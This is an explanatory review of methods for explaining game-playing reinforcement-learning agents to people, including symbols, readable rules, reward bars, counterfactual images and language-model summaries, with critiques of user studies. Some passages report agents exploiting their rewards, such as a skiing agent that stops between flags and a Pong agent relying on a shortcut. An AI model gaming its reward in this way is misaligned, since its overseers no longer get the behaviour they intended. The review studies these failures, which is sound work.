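Kambhampati and colleagues argue for symbols largely by objecting to two alternatives. One is for people to try to learn a network's internal representations, but Kambhampati and colleagues think that communication between people and machines should suit the people. The other is to exchange only data that both can take in, such as images, videos and recordings of movement. Kambhampati and colleagues call these "space time signal tubes" and count saliency maps among them. They contend that exchanging nothing else puts an "intolerably high cognitive load" on people, and that this may be why humans developed language. Even basketball players, who learn mostly by practice, have names for their moves.

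The concepts have to come from people, because a network is unlikely to form the same abstractions as a human. These concepts would also let people give the agent advice. In one of the group's systems, a person helps an agent learn a game by naming the objects that matter. An object detector turns the names into highlighted regions, so the person doesn't have to mark pixels by hand.

In the abstract of the 2022 conference version, Kambhampati and colleagues call their work a "blue sky paper". They set out a position and list research problems, but do not measure cognitive load. Their remark about the origin of language is a guess and could not show how demanding a particular display is. In the strategy-game experiment, people even found the named reward bars more demanding than the saliency maps.

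The argument for symbols is stronger as a claim about information than as a claim about effort. A short sentence can express a reason such as "because the switch is off", which a saliency map cannot express, however easy it is to read.

Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols in addition to images and videos, which is also a more moderate position than the phrase about cognitive load suggests. They would use saliency maps when a system lacks the concept it needs for an explanation. The system could highlight the relevant part of the screen and ask the person what matters there.

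### Answering "why not do it my way?"

Members of the same group had already built a system of this kind. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) starts from the question of why the agent didn't follow some other plan that the user had in mind, a question that saliency maps handle badly.

The main example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer climbs around rooms full of traps. The agent has to reach a key. It plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and walk to the key, at a total cost of 20. The user asks why it doesn't walk left instead of jumping.

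The system first tries the user's plan in the agent's model of the game, which can be a simulator. Walking left takes the explorer into the skull, so the plan fails at that step. If the user's plan had been as good as the agent's or better, the agent could have adopted it.

The system then describes the situation in the user's concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". Each concept has a classifier, a small program trained on examples to detect whether the concept is true at a given moment. For this game, the researchers chose ten concepts for each screen and added their opposites.

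Next, the system looks for a condition that walking left requires and that was missing when the plan failed. It starts with every concept that was false at that moment. It then makes random moves from points along the two plans to produce similar situations, and keeps those where walking left works. If a concept is false in any of these, walking left evidently doesn't require it, so the system rules it out.

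Suppose the candidate conditions are "on a ladder", "holding the key" and "no skull on the left". The system finds a moment when the explorer walks left across an open floor without the key, which rules out the ladder and the key. "No skull on the left" remains, because the explorer never walks safely into a skull. The system's explanation to the user is that moving left failed because there was a skull on the left.

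Some alternatives work but cost too much. To illustrate this, Sreedharan and colleagues imagine an extra action that attacks the skull. For a set of concepts C and an action a, the system finds the lowest cost it has seen:

cost(C, a) = minimum of cost(s, a) over the sampled situations s in which C is true

If attacking with a skull on the left always costs at least 500, the system can give the user that minimum. This is enough to show that the agent's plan, with its total cost of 20, is better.

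### How sure the system is

A concept can survive this search by luck, so each answer comes with a probability that it is right. Let P be the current probability that an action requires a concept, and q the share of all situations in which the concept is true. If the classifiers make no mistakes, then each time the action works with the concept present, the probability becomes

P′ = P / (P + q(1 − P))

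Suppose P starts at 0.5. If the concept is true in only 10 per cent of situations, one observation raises P to 0.91, because the concept was unlikely to be true by chance. If it is true in 99.9 per cent of situations, 100 observations raise P only to about 0.52.

This makes it hard to confirm conditions that are true most of the time, such as "no skull on the left". In the tests on Montezuma's Revenge, the system found the intended condition for all four failed plans, but its confidence averaged only about 0.50 for the three on the first screen, compared with 0.86 for the one on the fourth screen. The formula considers each concept separately, so confidence in the last remaining concept does not rise when the search has eliminated all the others. A user who saw "50 per cent" might dismiss a correct answer.

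### What the user study found

To test their explanations, Sreedharan and colleagues had twenty graduate students compare two explanations of why a plan had failed. One named the missing condition, and the other gave only the action that failed and when it failed. Nineteen students found the explanation with the missing condition more useful, although they rated the completeness of the explanation they chose at only about 3.5 out of 5.

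Another 20 participants compared explanations of why a plan cost too much. The main text reports that 16 preferred the explanation with concepts to a plain list of costs, but the appendix gives 14. In a two-sided binomial test, 16 out of 20 would be significant (p ≈ 0.01) but 14 would not (p ≈ 0.12), so the preference is uncertain.

The comparison with saliency maps used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. In this version, the player had to turn on a switch before pushing the box, but participants were not told this at the start. If they pushed too early, they saw an explanation and had to begin again. One group was told which condition was missing, while the other saw a saliency map, made with Greydanus and colleagues' method, that highlighted a region including the switch.

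| Explanation | People | Average time to finish | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 23 | 43.78 seconds | 35.87 |
| Saliency map | 25 | 134.24 seconds | 52.64 |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.021 for time and p = 0.038 for steps). The map group also took about twice as long per step. This fits the idea that maps require more mental effort, but the group may just have been confused about the rule, and nobody asked them to rate their effort.

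The result shows that a sentence can convey a rule that a highlighted region does not. But the test favoured the sentence, because it gave participants the fact they needed to solve the puzzle. The map came from an agent trained on the game and showed what affected the agent's estimate of future reward, not why a person's move had failed. As in the chess experiment, participants had to solve a puzzle, not predict or judge an agent.

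### Agents that play by readable rules

Another approach is to build agents whose policies people can read. Saulières counts 54 works in which the policy is understandable from the start, for example because it is a set of rules or a decision tree. Another 34 train a readable copy of an opaque policy. Even a clear copy can differ from the original, a problem that doesn't arise when the readable policy itself chooses the agent's actions.

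Delfosse and colleagues discovered the Pong shortcut with an agent of this kind. Their agents, called SCoBots, have a concept bottleneck, which means they can base their actions only on named quantities. An agent starts with a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, sizes and colours. Fixed formulas then calculate relations such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions from these numbers. Finally, the researchers train a decision tree to imitate the network, and the tree plays the game.

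A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In a skiing game, for example, the agent turned right because the skier was more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag. These tests explain the move about as directly as possible because they produced it.

In Pong, the tests mostly compared the heights of the agent's and opponent's paddles, and made little use of the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on the opponent's paddle instead because the ball flickers, which makes it a less reliable guide.

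A viewer could conclude much more from this rule than from the saliency maps of ordinary Pong agents.

| Question about the agent | Saliency map | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| What does it use? | The ball and both paddles | Mostly the heights of the two paddles |
| How does it use them? | The viewer has to guess | It moves according to the gap between them |
| What if the opponent's paddle stops moving? | The map gives no prediction | The agent will probably misplace its own paddle |
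| What could a developer change? | The map suggests nothing in particular | Remove the opponent from the list of objects |

The map and the rule came from different agents, so this does not compare two explanations of the same policy. The people who understood the rule were the researchers who had built the agent, and they did not test whether ordinary users would notice the problem.

The rule led to a simple repair. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the objects the agent could use and retrained it. The agent then averaged 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, so it had not needed the shortcut. It could also play when the opponent was invisible.

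Named quantities do not guarantee that an agent will do what its developers want. In the skiing game, the researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next pair of flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and moved down the slope only after they added another reward for speed.

Other readable agents learn shortcuts too, although readable rules make the shortcuts easier to find. Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people practise an Atari game and then play a changed version, which was usually easier. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. Agents that received lists of objects coped well with changes of colour, unlike pixel-level agents, but most did much worse when the gameplay changed. Those that used decision trees lost less than 30 per cent of their performance in nine games.

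### Keeping the rules short

A decision tree with hundreds of tests is no easier to follow than a cluttered saliency map. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* with Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots enemies and has to surface for air. An earlier system that used rules to choose every action needed 16 rules with 46 conditions and checked an average of 23.56 conditions per decision.

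Their own system, NEXUS, uses rules only to choose between three skills. If the submarine is low on oxygen or has picked up all the divers, it surfaces. Otherwise, it fights if an enemy is close. If no enemy is close, it rescues a diver if one is available and fights if not. This takes four rules and an average of three checks. A separate neural network with its own reward carries out each skill. A language model drafts the rules and rewards from the game's manual, and a person checks them.

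The rules are short because neural networks still handle the steering and shooting. A user can learn from the rules why the submarine is surfacing, but not why it swerved left on the way up. In another version of NEXUS, several rules can apply at once and a network chooses between the skills they permit, so the rules only partly explain even the choice of skill.

NEXUS did well at the goals described in the manuals. In Seaquest, it rescued more divers than the ordinary agents, which mainly shot enemies for points. It is still unknown whether people understand it better. Emunds and colleagues counted rules and conditions and left a user study for later.

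### Do the words mean what they seem to?

To follow a rule such as "go right if you are left of a ladder", the agent needs a precise definition of "left of". In Kangaroo, a game with several platforms, a useful definition includes being on the same platform as the ladder. In Seaquest, the submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. Programmers usually write these definitions by hand for each game.

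In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) let the agent learn the relations between objects instead. For each relation, a small network takes the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects and returns a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). A language model supplies a first definition. Training then rewards the agent for playing well and penalises it for departing from that definition, though the penalty can fade over time.

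In Kangaroo, the agents played better as their definitions moved away from the language model's. Some of the changes were sensible, such as learning to take the platform into account. But Shindo and colleagues also found faulty definitions, mostly when the penalty was too weak. In one case, "left of the ladder" counted as true near an unrelated ladder on another platform. "On the ladder" was biased towards the top platform, probably because reaching it earned a large reward.

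Someone who read only the rules would miss this, because they would assume the familiar words had their ordinary meaning, much as some Pac-Man viewers assumed that wide highlighting meant careful play. Shindo and colleagues found the errors by drawing heatmaps of where each relation was true. These heatmaps show that people may need a picture to check even a symbolic explanation, though they were not saliency maps.

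### Missing words and mistaken detectors

A user's list of concepts will often leave out something important. Sreedharan and colleagues' system can sometimes detect this, because if the search rules out every concept, a new one is needed. Members of the group later built a system that can learn a missing concept from the user, described in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022). The user states a preference about how an agent should behave in a version of Minecraft. If the preference involves an unknown concept, the system learns it from the user's feedback, using causal links to known concepts to reduce the feedback needed.

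The harder case is when a wrong concept survives. In the Sokoban game, the switch is a green square that turns pink when it is on. Suppose someone lists "there is a pink square" but nobody lists "the switch is on". The pink square would be there every time a push worked, so the system would report it as the missing condition. The answer would fit all the evidence, yet a player might not realise that the square was a switch.

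Concepts often overlap in this way. Many of the concepts users suggested for Sokoban described similar or identical things, although the confidence calculation treated them as independent. Kambhampati and colleagues recognise a related danger when a system interprets people's advice, and recommend that it always assign some uncertainty to its conclusions.

Collecting concepts also takes work. Six people supplied 25 concepts for the switch game, but the researchers then had to write programs to find an average of about 200 examples of each before they could train the classifiers. To reduce this work, they propose building shared collections of concepts for common tasks and using existing object detectors for everyday scenes.

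The consequences of a classifier's or detector's mistakes depend on the type of system. If an agent with readable rules fails to detect an enemy, it acts as though the enemy isn't there, so the rule still explains what it did. When a separate program explains an opaque agent, a mistake can affect the explanation without affecting the agent's behavior. Some of Sreedharan and colleagues' classifiers made so many errors that the search eliminated the correct condition. The researchers therefore switched to a version of the search that allows for errors and discards a concept only when its probability becomes very low.

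Most of these Atari systems avoid having to find objects in images. Delfosse and colleagues and Shindo and colleagues take the objects' positions from the console's memory, and Emunds and colleagues get them directly from a rebuilt version of the games. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) is an exception. It uses neural networks to turn images into symbols, then learns readable rules from expert play, with records of human gaze as extra guidance.

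To simulate imperfect vision, Delfosse and colleagues hid 5 per cent of the objects and shifted the rest by a few pixels. Agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents chose their actions with neural networks, so the test doesn't show that decision trees would work equally well. Lists of objects also leave out some things that matter, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

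### When the explanation is true of the game but not of the agent

A good reason for a move may not be the agent's reason. If a user asked why a pixel-level Pong agent that uses the shortcut didn't keep its paddle still, Sreedharan and colleagues' method could give the answer that the ball would have gone past. This would be correct, because the method produces answers by trying out moves in a model of the game, but it would hide that the agent was watching its opponent.

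The computational tests could not reveal this problem. The researchers played the games themselves to find the alternative plans and, in Sokoban, to produce the agent's plan. The system identified rules of the game, but it did not have to discover what a trained network had used.

Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations assume the agent reasons correctly from its model. If it doesn't, they say, people may trust it more than they should, and other tests have to check whether its behaviour fits the explanation. They add that the explanations can still be useful when a person and a machine plan together and the only question is which plan is better. This is a fair defence, but it means giving up the claim to explain how the agent decided. A saliency map has an advantage here because it comes from the agent's own network, even if it may be unfaithful.

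Readable policies reduce the problem unless a neural network shares control with the rules. In the full version of the games, Shindo and colleagues' agents combine the two:

π = β × π_network + (1 − β) × π_rules

Here π is the probability of each action, and β is the network's share of control. Suppose the rules always choose right, the network always chooses left, and β is 0.9. The agent will go left nine times out of ten, and anyone who has read only the rules will usually predict the wrong move. A display would therefore need to show which part is in charge. It could do so in these games, because the agents' rules for sharing control are readable. In Kangaroo, for example, the network takes over when a monkey is near.

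### Skills that resist words

People can ride bicycles without being able to say how they balance, and some of what an agent learns may be similar. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that such tacit knowledge cannot be written down, however long the description. As evidence, it cites the decades scientists and engineers spent trying to turn experts' knowledge into explicit rules.

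That history shows that the task is very hard, but not that it is impossible. A symbolic explanation also doesn't have to describe a whole skill. "There is a skull on the left" is a good reason for jumping, even if nobody can put the timing of the jump into words. Sreedharan and colleagues report just one missing condition because research on explanation suggests that people prefer a selective answer to a complete one.

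Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some tasks rely mainly on tacit knowledge, which is partly why they want to keep images and demonstrations available. They also expect that very capable systems may use concepts that people don't have yet and would have to teach people those concepts. As a first step, they point to a study of the chess concepts learned by the program AlphaZero.

The usefulness of a partial reason depends on what the user needs to know. If the explorer jumps and the user wonders why, the skull is enough of an explanation. If it jumps too late and dies, the cause is probably the timing, which the sentence about the skull leaves out. NEXUS has the same limit, since its rules can show that the submarine was trying to surface but not why its network steered it into a shark.

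## Experiments comparing highlighting with bars, examples and words

Emunds and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand NEXUS's rules, but other researchers have tested alternatives to highlighting, including reward bars, example videos, altered game screens and written explanations. Few of these experiments also had a group that saw saliency maps. The fullest comparison is by Towers and colleagues, who asked people to name a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal.

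### Naming an agent's goal

The four agents played from the screen image. One had learned to eat dots, one to eat power pills and blue ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life as quickly as possible. The 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the agent playing from a similar situation during its training
- a graph and written description of the reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps
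- a sentence describing the agent's next action
- a SARFA map of that action

Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Participants rated their own understanding and confidence on scales from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Goals identified | Understanding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.48 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.94 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.25 |
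| SARFA map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.98 |

Forty-four people got at least three of their four answers right with the videos, while five did with the SARFA maps, the number expected from guessing.

For all four goals, the most common answer among people shown SARFA maps was wrong. Towers and colleagues take this to mean that people consistently misread the maps, perhaps because the features people considered important for a goal differed from those important to the network. But if everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer would still have been wrong for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The results show that the maps gave people no useful information about the goal, but not that the maps misled them.

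People shown the expected rewards did better than guessing mainly because of one agent. They recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5 per cent of the time, but averaged only about 30 per cent on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. People shown the next-action sentences did best on the agent that was trying to survive, recognising it 46.5 per cent of the time. This was partly because they chose that answer too often, giving it 144 times out of 400 when it was right only 100 times.

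The videos had an advantage because they showed a series of moves, while a SARFA map or a next-action sentence covered only one. An agent that eats dots and an agent that avoids ghosts may make the same moves for a while, and a map of one of those moves might look the same for both agents. A fairer test of highlighting would have compared videos with and without highlighting, as the Pac-Man video experiment did.

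Other weaknesses affected all four explanations and may have lowered their scores. The agents sometimes played badly even for their own goals, some participants said the task or the explanations were confusing, and the survey did not check whether people were still paying attention after the introductory questions.

Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy only for the videos. With the videos, people were right in 31 per cent of the answers they called "unconfident" and 60 per cent of those they called "very confident". With the next-action sentences, they were right in only 21 per cent of their 48 "very confident" answers. They rated these sentences almost as highly for understanding as the videos, although their answers with the sentences were hardly more accurate than guessing. The expected rewards came second in accuracy and last in both ratings.

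### Reward bars in place of maps

The Pac-Man video experiment suggested that users found saliency maps hard to interpret. Septon, Huber and colleagues therefore replaced the maps with reward bars in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). Reward bars had helped people describe the agent in the strategy-game experiment. For Pac-Man, they used bars for ordinary pellets, power pills, blue ghosts and dying.

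The bars show the reward forecasts that the agent uses to choose its action, whereas a saliency map is an estimate made after training. But the bars do not show what on the screen led to a forecast, so they cannot always replace a map. They also require an agent built to make separate forecasts, while perturbation saliency works on existing agents.

Septon and colleagues ran one experiment with a highway game and another with Pac-Man. The highway agents received a list of 25 numbers describing the traffic, while the Pac-Man agents played from pixels. After exclusions, the highway experiment had 127 participants and the Pac-Man experiment had 159.

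The highway agents earned different amounts for speeding up, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. The "Fast and Furious" agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping right. For each pair of rewards, participants had to say which one an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

As in the Pac-Man video experiment, half of the participants saw situations chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and half saw randomly sampled ones. Within each half, some people watched short videos, while others saw a still image of each situation with reward bars underneath.

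In Pac-Man, both groups with bars did better than both groups with videos (p < 0.001 in each comparison). The differences in the highway game were smaller but still significant (p between 0.014 and 0.018). The HIGHLIGHTS videos were better than the random ones in Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not in the highway game. When people had the bars, choosing the situations carefully made no significant difference overall.

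People found it harder to use the bars when an agent's preferences were close. For the Fast and Furious agent, 55 per cent of answers were right with bars and HIGHLIGHTS situations, and 44 per cent with bars and random situations. The figures for the two kinds of video were 26 and 18 per cent. One of the Pac-Man agents slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pellets, and no group recognised this more than 31 per cent of the time, which is about as often as they would have by guessing among the three possible answers.

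Septon and colleagues see signs in these two cases that HIGHLIGHTS adds something to the bars. The evidence is weak, because the groups' confidence intervals overlap and the researchers picked these agents out of seven.

Confidence was about the same in every group, and so was satisfaction in the highway experiment, even though some groups gave better answers. In Pac-Man, satisfaction averaged between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7 in the groups that saw bars, HIGHLIGHTS videos, or bars combined with HIGHLIGHTS situations. It averaged 4.93 for people who saw random videos, but Huber reports that this difference was not significant. People with bars were no more satisfied than people with HIGHLIGHTS videos, although they knew much more about the agents' priorities.

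### Why the bars have not beaten the maps directly

Huber takes the success of the bars, after saliency maps did poorly in a similar experiment, as support for building explanations into the agent rather than adding them later. But Septon and colleagues had no group with saliency maps, and the two experiments also used different agents and asked different questions. The maps moved with a video, while people could study the bars for as long as they liked, so the maps might have done better as still images.

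The questions also suited the bars, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to say which reward mattered more to the agent, and the bars showed how much of each reward it expected, so participants could often answer by finding the tallest bar. A question about whether the agent had noticed a particular ghost would have favoured a map.

The researchers determined the Pac-Man agents' preferences by watching several full games and looking at the agents' Q-values. This is reasonable, because the Q-values determine an agent's actions, but it means the right answers came partly from the same kind of numbers that the bars displayed. The experiment therefore mostly tested whether people could read the bars and generalise from five situations, and did not test whether they could predict an agent's moves.

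*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tested bars alongside a display of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. With either display alone, people identified the agents' preferences more often than they would have by guessing, and with both they did significantly better. But when the situations shown were just common ones, people with only one display did not always do better than guessing. The researchers note that changing a single action often has little effect, because the agent can undo it on the next move. They suggest combining these displays with saliency maps in future work.

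### Screens that would have led to a different move

A counterfactual image instead shows how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. In an example from *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023), Pac-Man does not take the shortest route to a pill. The agent may be avoiding a ghost, or it may not have recognised the route. The counterfactual image shows the same maze without the ghost, where the agent would take the shortest route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

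Unlike a saliency map, the counterfactual image shows what difference the ghost made, but it is useful only if the agent would act differently given the altered screen.

Huber and colleagues make these images with a generative adversarial network, in which one network creates pictures and another judges them. They first sort thousands of game screens by the action the agent chose. The generator then learns to turn a "left" screen into a "right" screen, much as similar programs turn photographs of horses into zebras. The training rewards it for making realistic screens and for making ones that the judging network assigns to the new action. To discourage unnecessary changes, it also has to be able to reverse its work:

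reconstruction error = average of ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

Here, s is the original screen, a is the agent's action, a′ is the alternative, and G is the generator. If the generator changes a "left" screen into a "right" one and back, the result should match the original.

This training uses a judging network in place of the agent. The network learns to imitate the agent's choices but can get them wrong. When Huber and colleagues gave the altered screens to the three Pac-Man agents, 46 to 59 per cent of the screens produced the intended action, compared with 20 to 28 per cent for an earlier method. Some failures may come from the test, because these agents normally receive four successive frames and the researchers gave them four copies of one altered frame, which show no movement.

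In the user study, all participants saw five important situations for each of three pixel-level agents, along with the action the agent took. One group saw nothing else. The other two groups could move a slider that gradually changed each screen into a counterfactual one, made by either the new method or the earlier one. Participants had to pick the object that mattered most to each agent, for one point per agent.

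People with the new images averaged 1.65 points out of 3, compared with 0.80 for people without any (p = 0.001) and 1.18 for people with the earlier kind (p = 0.038). This is one of the better results for explaining pixel-level agents, because the experiment used the same agents and situations with and without the explanation.

The way the researchers excluded participants may have exaggerated the gain. They recruited 30 people for each group and removed anyone who answered carelessly or never looked at a counterfactual image. This left 23 people with the new images, 28 with the earlier ones and all 30 in the group without images. Nobody in that last group could be removed for not looking at images, so the groups with images may have ended up with more diligent people.

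Huber and colleagues expected the images from the earlier method to mislead people, since most did not change the agent's action, but people who saw them scored higher than people who saw none. The published one-sided test for harm gave a p-value of 0.953, so a one-sided test for benefit would have given about 0.047. Seeing which objects changed may have given people a useful hint even when the image as a whole misrepresented the agent. According to Huber and colleagues, the earlier method had already helped people spot a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own laser cannon, because the cannon never changed in the images.

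Neither kind of image helped people choose the agent that would score more points or survive longer. To make that choice, a person has to know which strategy works as well as what each agent pursues. Huber and colleagues say that people often assume a Pac-Man agent that lives longer will score more, although chasing blue ghosts can earn more points.

The images also made people less satisfied. After the first task, satisfaction averaged 3.77 out of 5 without images and 3.20 with the earlier kind (p = 0.004). Huber and colleagues report only that people with the new images were not more satisfied than people without any, but their one-sided test gave p = 0.996, so a test in the opposite direction would give about 0.004. People with the new images, who understood the agents best, were therefore probably less satisfied than people with no explanation. Some complained about visual flaws in the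 generated screens, and Huber and colleagues suspect that the images took more effort to interpret.

They also compare results across three Pac-Man experiments. People achieved 37 per cent of the maximum score with saliency maps, 50 per cent with counterfactual images and 60 per cent with reward bars. The figure for counterfactual images should apparently be 55 per cent, since the score was 1.65 out of 3. The ranking means little because guessing would produce a different score in each experiment. The saliency experiment took points away for wrong objects, the counterfactual experiment gave one point for the right object, and the bar experiment asked people to compare pairs of rewards.

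### A picture of what the agent needed

The generated pictures in the coffee-making experiment by Singh and colleagues are also counterfactual images, but they come from the agent's own model of how the world changes. This model learns to predict the result of an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second model on the same experience in reverse, so it predicts what came before. If the user would have preferred a different action, the first model predicts the result of that action, and the second works back from it to what the scene should have looked like beforehand.

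The pictures helped people find some causes of failure more than others. When the researchers had moved an essential object, 86 per cent of people with the pictures found the cause, compared with 33 per cent of those without. When they had removed an object that the recipe did not need, the figures were 27 and 3 per cent. Guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time, so this second cause was hard to find even with the pictures.

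The test suited the pictures because the researchers had deliberately trained agents that could not cope with changes. Each agent had learned only one layout, so its model could clearly show what was out of place. An agent trained in many kitchens might not have one expected scene to show.

People with the pictures were also more satisfied (p ≈ 0.004) and trusted the system more (p ≈ 0.03). Here better ratings did go with better answers. But the higher trust may not be a good sign, because participants had just watched the agent struggle in all four scenarios. Someone who understands why an agent cannot make coffee after a cup has moved might reasonably trust it less. The questionnaire did not separate trust in the agent from trust in the reports about its mistakes.

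### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain agents in ordinary sentences, but they sometimes hallucinate, stating things that are false. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce hallucinations by basing the explanations on a decision tree, a simpler model that they trained to imitate the agent. They recorded which of the tree's tests led to the current action and asked the language model to explain the action from those tests.

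The agents worked in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents dealt with rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. Both kinds might walk east at a given moment, so that move alone would not show which strategy an agent was following.

In 20 such cases where the agent was exploring first, the language model GPT-4 identified the strategy correctly 18 times when given the tree's tests. It was never right when given only a record of the agent's moves, because it assumed that the agent would rescue people as soon as possible. A person who assumes that a Pong agent follows the ball makes a similar mistake, so a fluent explanation from either can reflect what the writer expects a sensible agent to do.

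Zhang and colleagues then tested 29 people, mostly on what the agent would do next. Participants made a prediction, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanation came from the language model given the tree's tests, the language model given recorded moves, a fixed template that listed the tree's tests, or a human expert.

With the tree-based explanations, the odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high as with no explanation (p < 0.01) and about 14 times as high as with explanations based on recorded moves (p < 0.001). People therefore seem to have predicted less accurately with explanations based on recorded moves than with no explanation. Having a second try also does not seem to be the only reason people improved. The tree-based explanations did not differ significantly from the expert's, but with 29 people this does not show that they were equally good.

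Participants' preferences did not match how much the explanations helped them predict. They did not significantly prefer the tree-based explanations to the ones based on recorded moves, although only the tree-based ones helped. They did prefer the expert's explanations to the tree-based ones (p < 0.001), despite predicting about as well with either. In interviews, some people admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but said they liked it anyway, because it could have been true of some other agent.

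Hallucinations generally had no significant effect on people's predictions or preferences. This may be because a false detail can be harmless. For example, an explanation might mention a room that does not exist and still make clear that the agent is exploring.

The experiment also did not show that people could spot hallucinations. The odds of marking an explanation as wrong were 1.6 times as high when it contained a hallucination, but the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about 0.3 to 10. People could therefore be quite good at spotting hallucinations or unable to do it at all. Zhang and colleagues conclude that "humans cannot reliably detect hallucinations", which is a stronger claim than their data support. The result is still a reason not to rely on users to catch mistakes.

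### Written summaries against video clips

A written explanation can also describe an agent's behaviour as a whole. For *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door in a simple grid. A program turned every observation and action into a sentence, then GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, summarised the patterns in the record.

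Six graduate students who worked on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered about 81 per cent of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students agreed with about 82 per cent of the language model's points, counted in the same way. One rejected point was that an agent "frequently checks for walls", which describes an inner process not visible in the video. Some of the other rejected points may have been true of episodes the students had not watched.

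Admoni and colleagues then compared the written summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study of 192 people. After watching a longer video of an agent, participants rated the written summary much higher than the HIGHLIGHTS video on average (p < 10⁻³³), and 75.5 per cent preferred it for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

In a second task, participants used one kind of summary to work out which of three short videos showed the same agent. The three questions covered an agent that went efficiently for the key and the door, one that could see only a small area, and one that moved at random. Participants did better than guessing with both kinds of summary. The written summaries did not significantly change accuracy on any question, but they made participants significantly more confident on the question about the agent with limited sight.

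Only about half of the participants got each kind of summary, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in accuracy. But the gap in ratings was much larger. If the ratings had reflected how much people learned about the agents from each summary, those who got written summaries should also have been clearly more accurate in the matching task.

One participant said that the agent sometimes turned corners for no visible reason, but "the summary explains why". The language model that wrote the summary had no access to the agent's network, so it could only infer reasons from the same kind of behaviour that the participant could see. Another participant called the information in the summary objective, in contrast to their own interpretation of the video, although the summary was also an interpretation.

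Both studies used agents whose surroundings a program could describe exactly. Zhang and colleagues' method needs a structured list of facts and cannot take images. Admoni and colleagues suggest using object detectors or image-captioning models for more complex settings, but the explanation would omit any object these models missed. Neither study included saliency maps or showed that written explanations would help people understand an agent that acts from pixels.

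### Why ratings are a poor substitute for a test

Ratings alone would have led researchers to reject the counterfactual images, which helped people understand the agents, and to see a large advantage in the written summaries, which had no measurable effect on matching. However, the videos in the goal-identification experiment and the pictures in the coffee experiment came first in both ratings and accuracy. The researchers needed a test of understanding to know whether the ratings reflected how well an explanation worked.

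There are several plausible reasons for the gap. A person who sees only a few game screens may be satisfied because they don't realise how much is missing. A counterfactual image takes more work to interpret and can reveal that the agent is more complicated than it looked. People can like a well-written paragraph even when its interpretation is wrong, because it saves them from having to interpret the agent's behaviour themselves.

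Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings show what people think of an explanation, while its effectiveness depends on what it enables them to do. Researchers seldom measure either. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

Asking people to predict an agent's next move can be a poor test of understanding, because the move may be easy to guess, and someone who predicts it correctly may not know what the agent will do a hundred moves later. Asking about the agent's goal avoids this, but it requires several agents trained on different rewards, and someone who knows the goal may still be unable to predict a move. In both tests, the explanation must not state the answer. Gyevnar and Towers note that this rules out some explanations that would help a real user, such as one that names the agent's next action.

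Which explanation works best also depends on the test. People shown SARFA maps did no better than chance at naming a goal, yet the maps helped chess players find a move. Reward bars did well when the question was about rewards. So a result from one task is weak evidence about another, even for the same agent and the same people.

Gyevnar and Towers accept that ratings can still show what people prefer. This matters because users outside an experiment can ignore an explanation they dislike. Even in a paid study, Huber and colleagues needed a rule to exclude people who had never looked at a counterfactual image.
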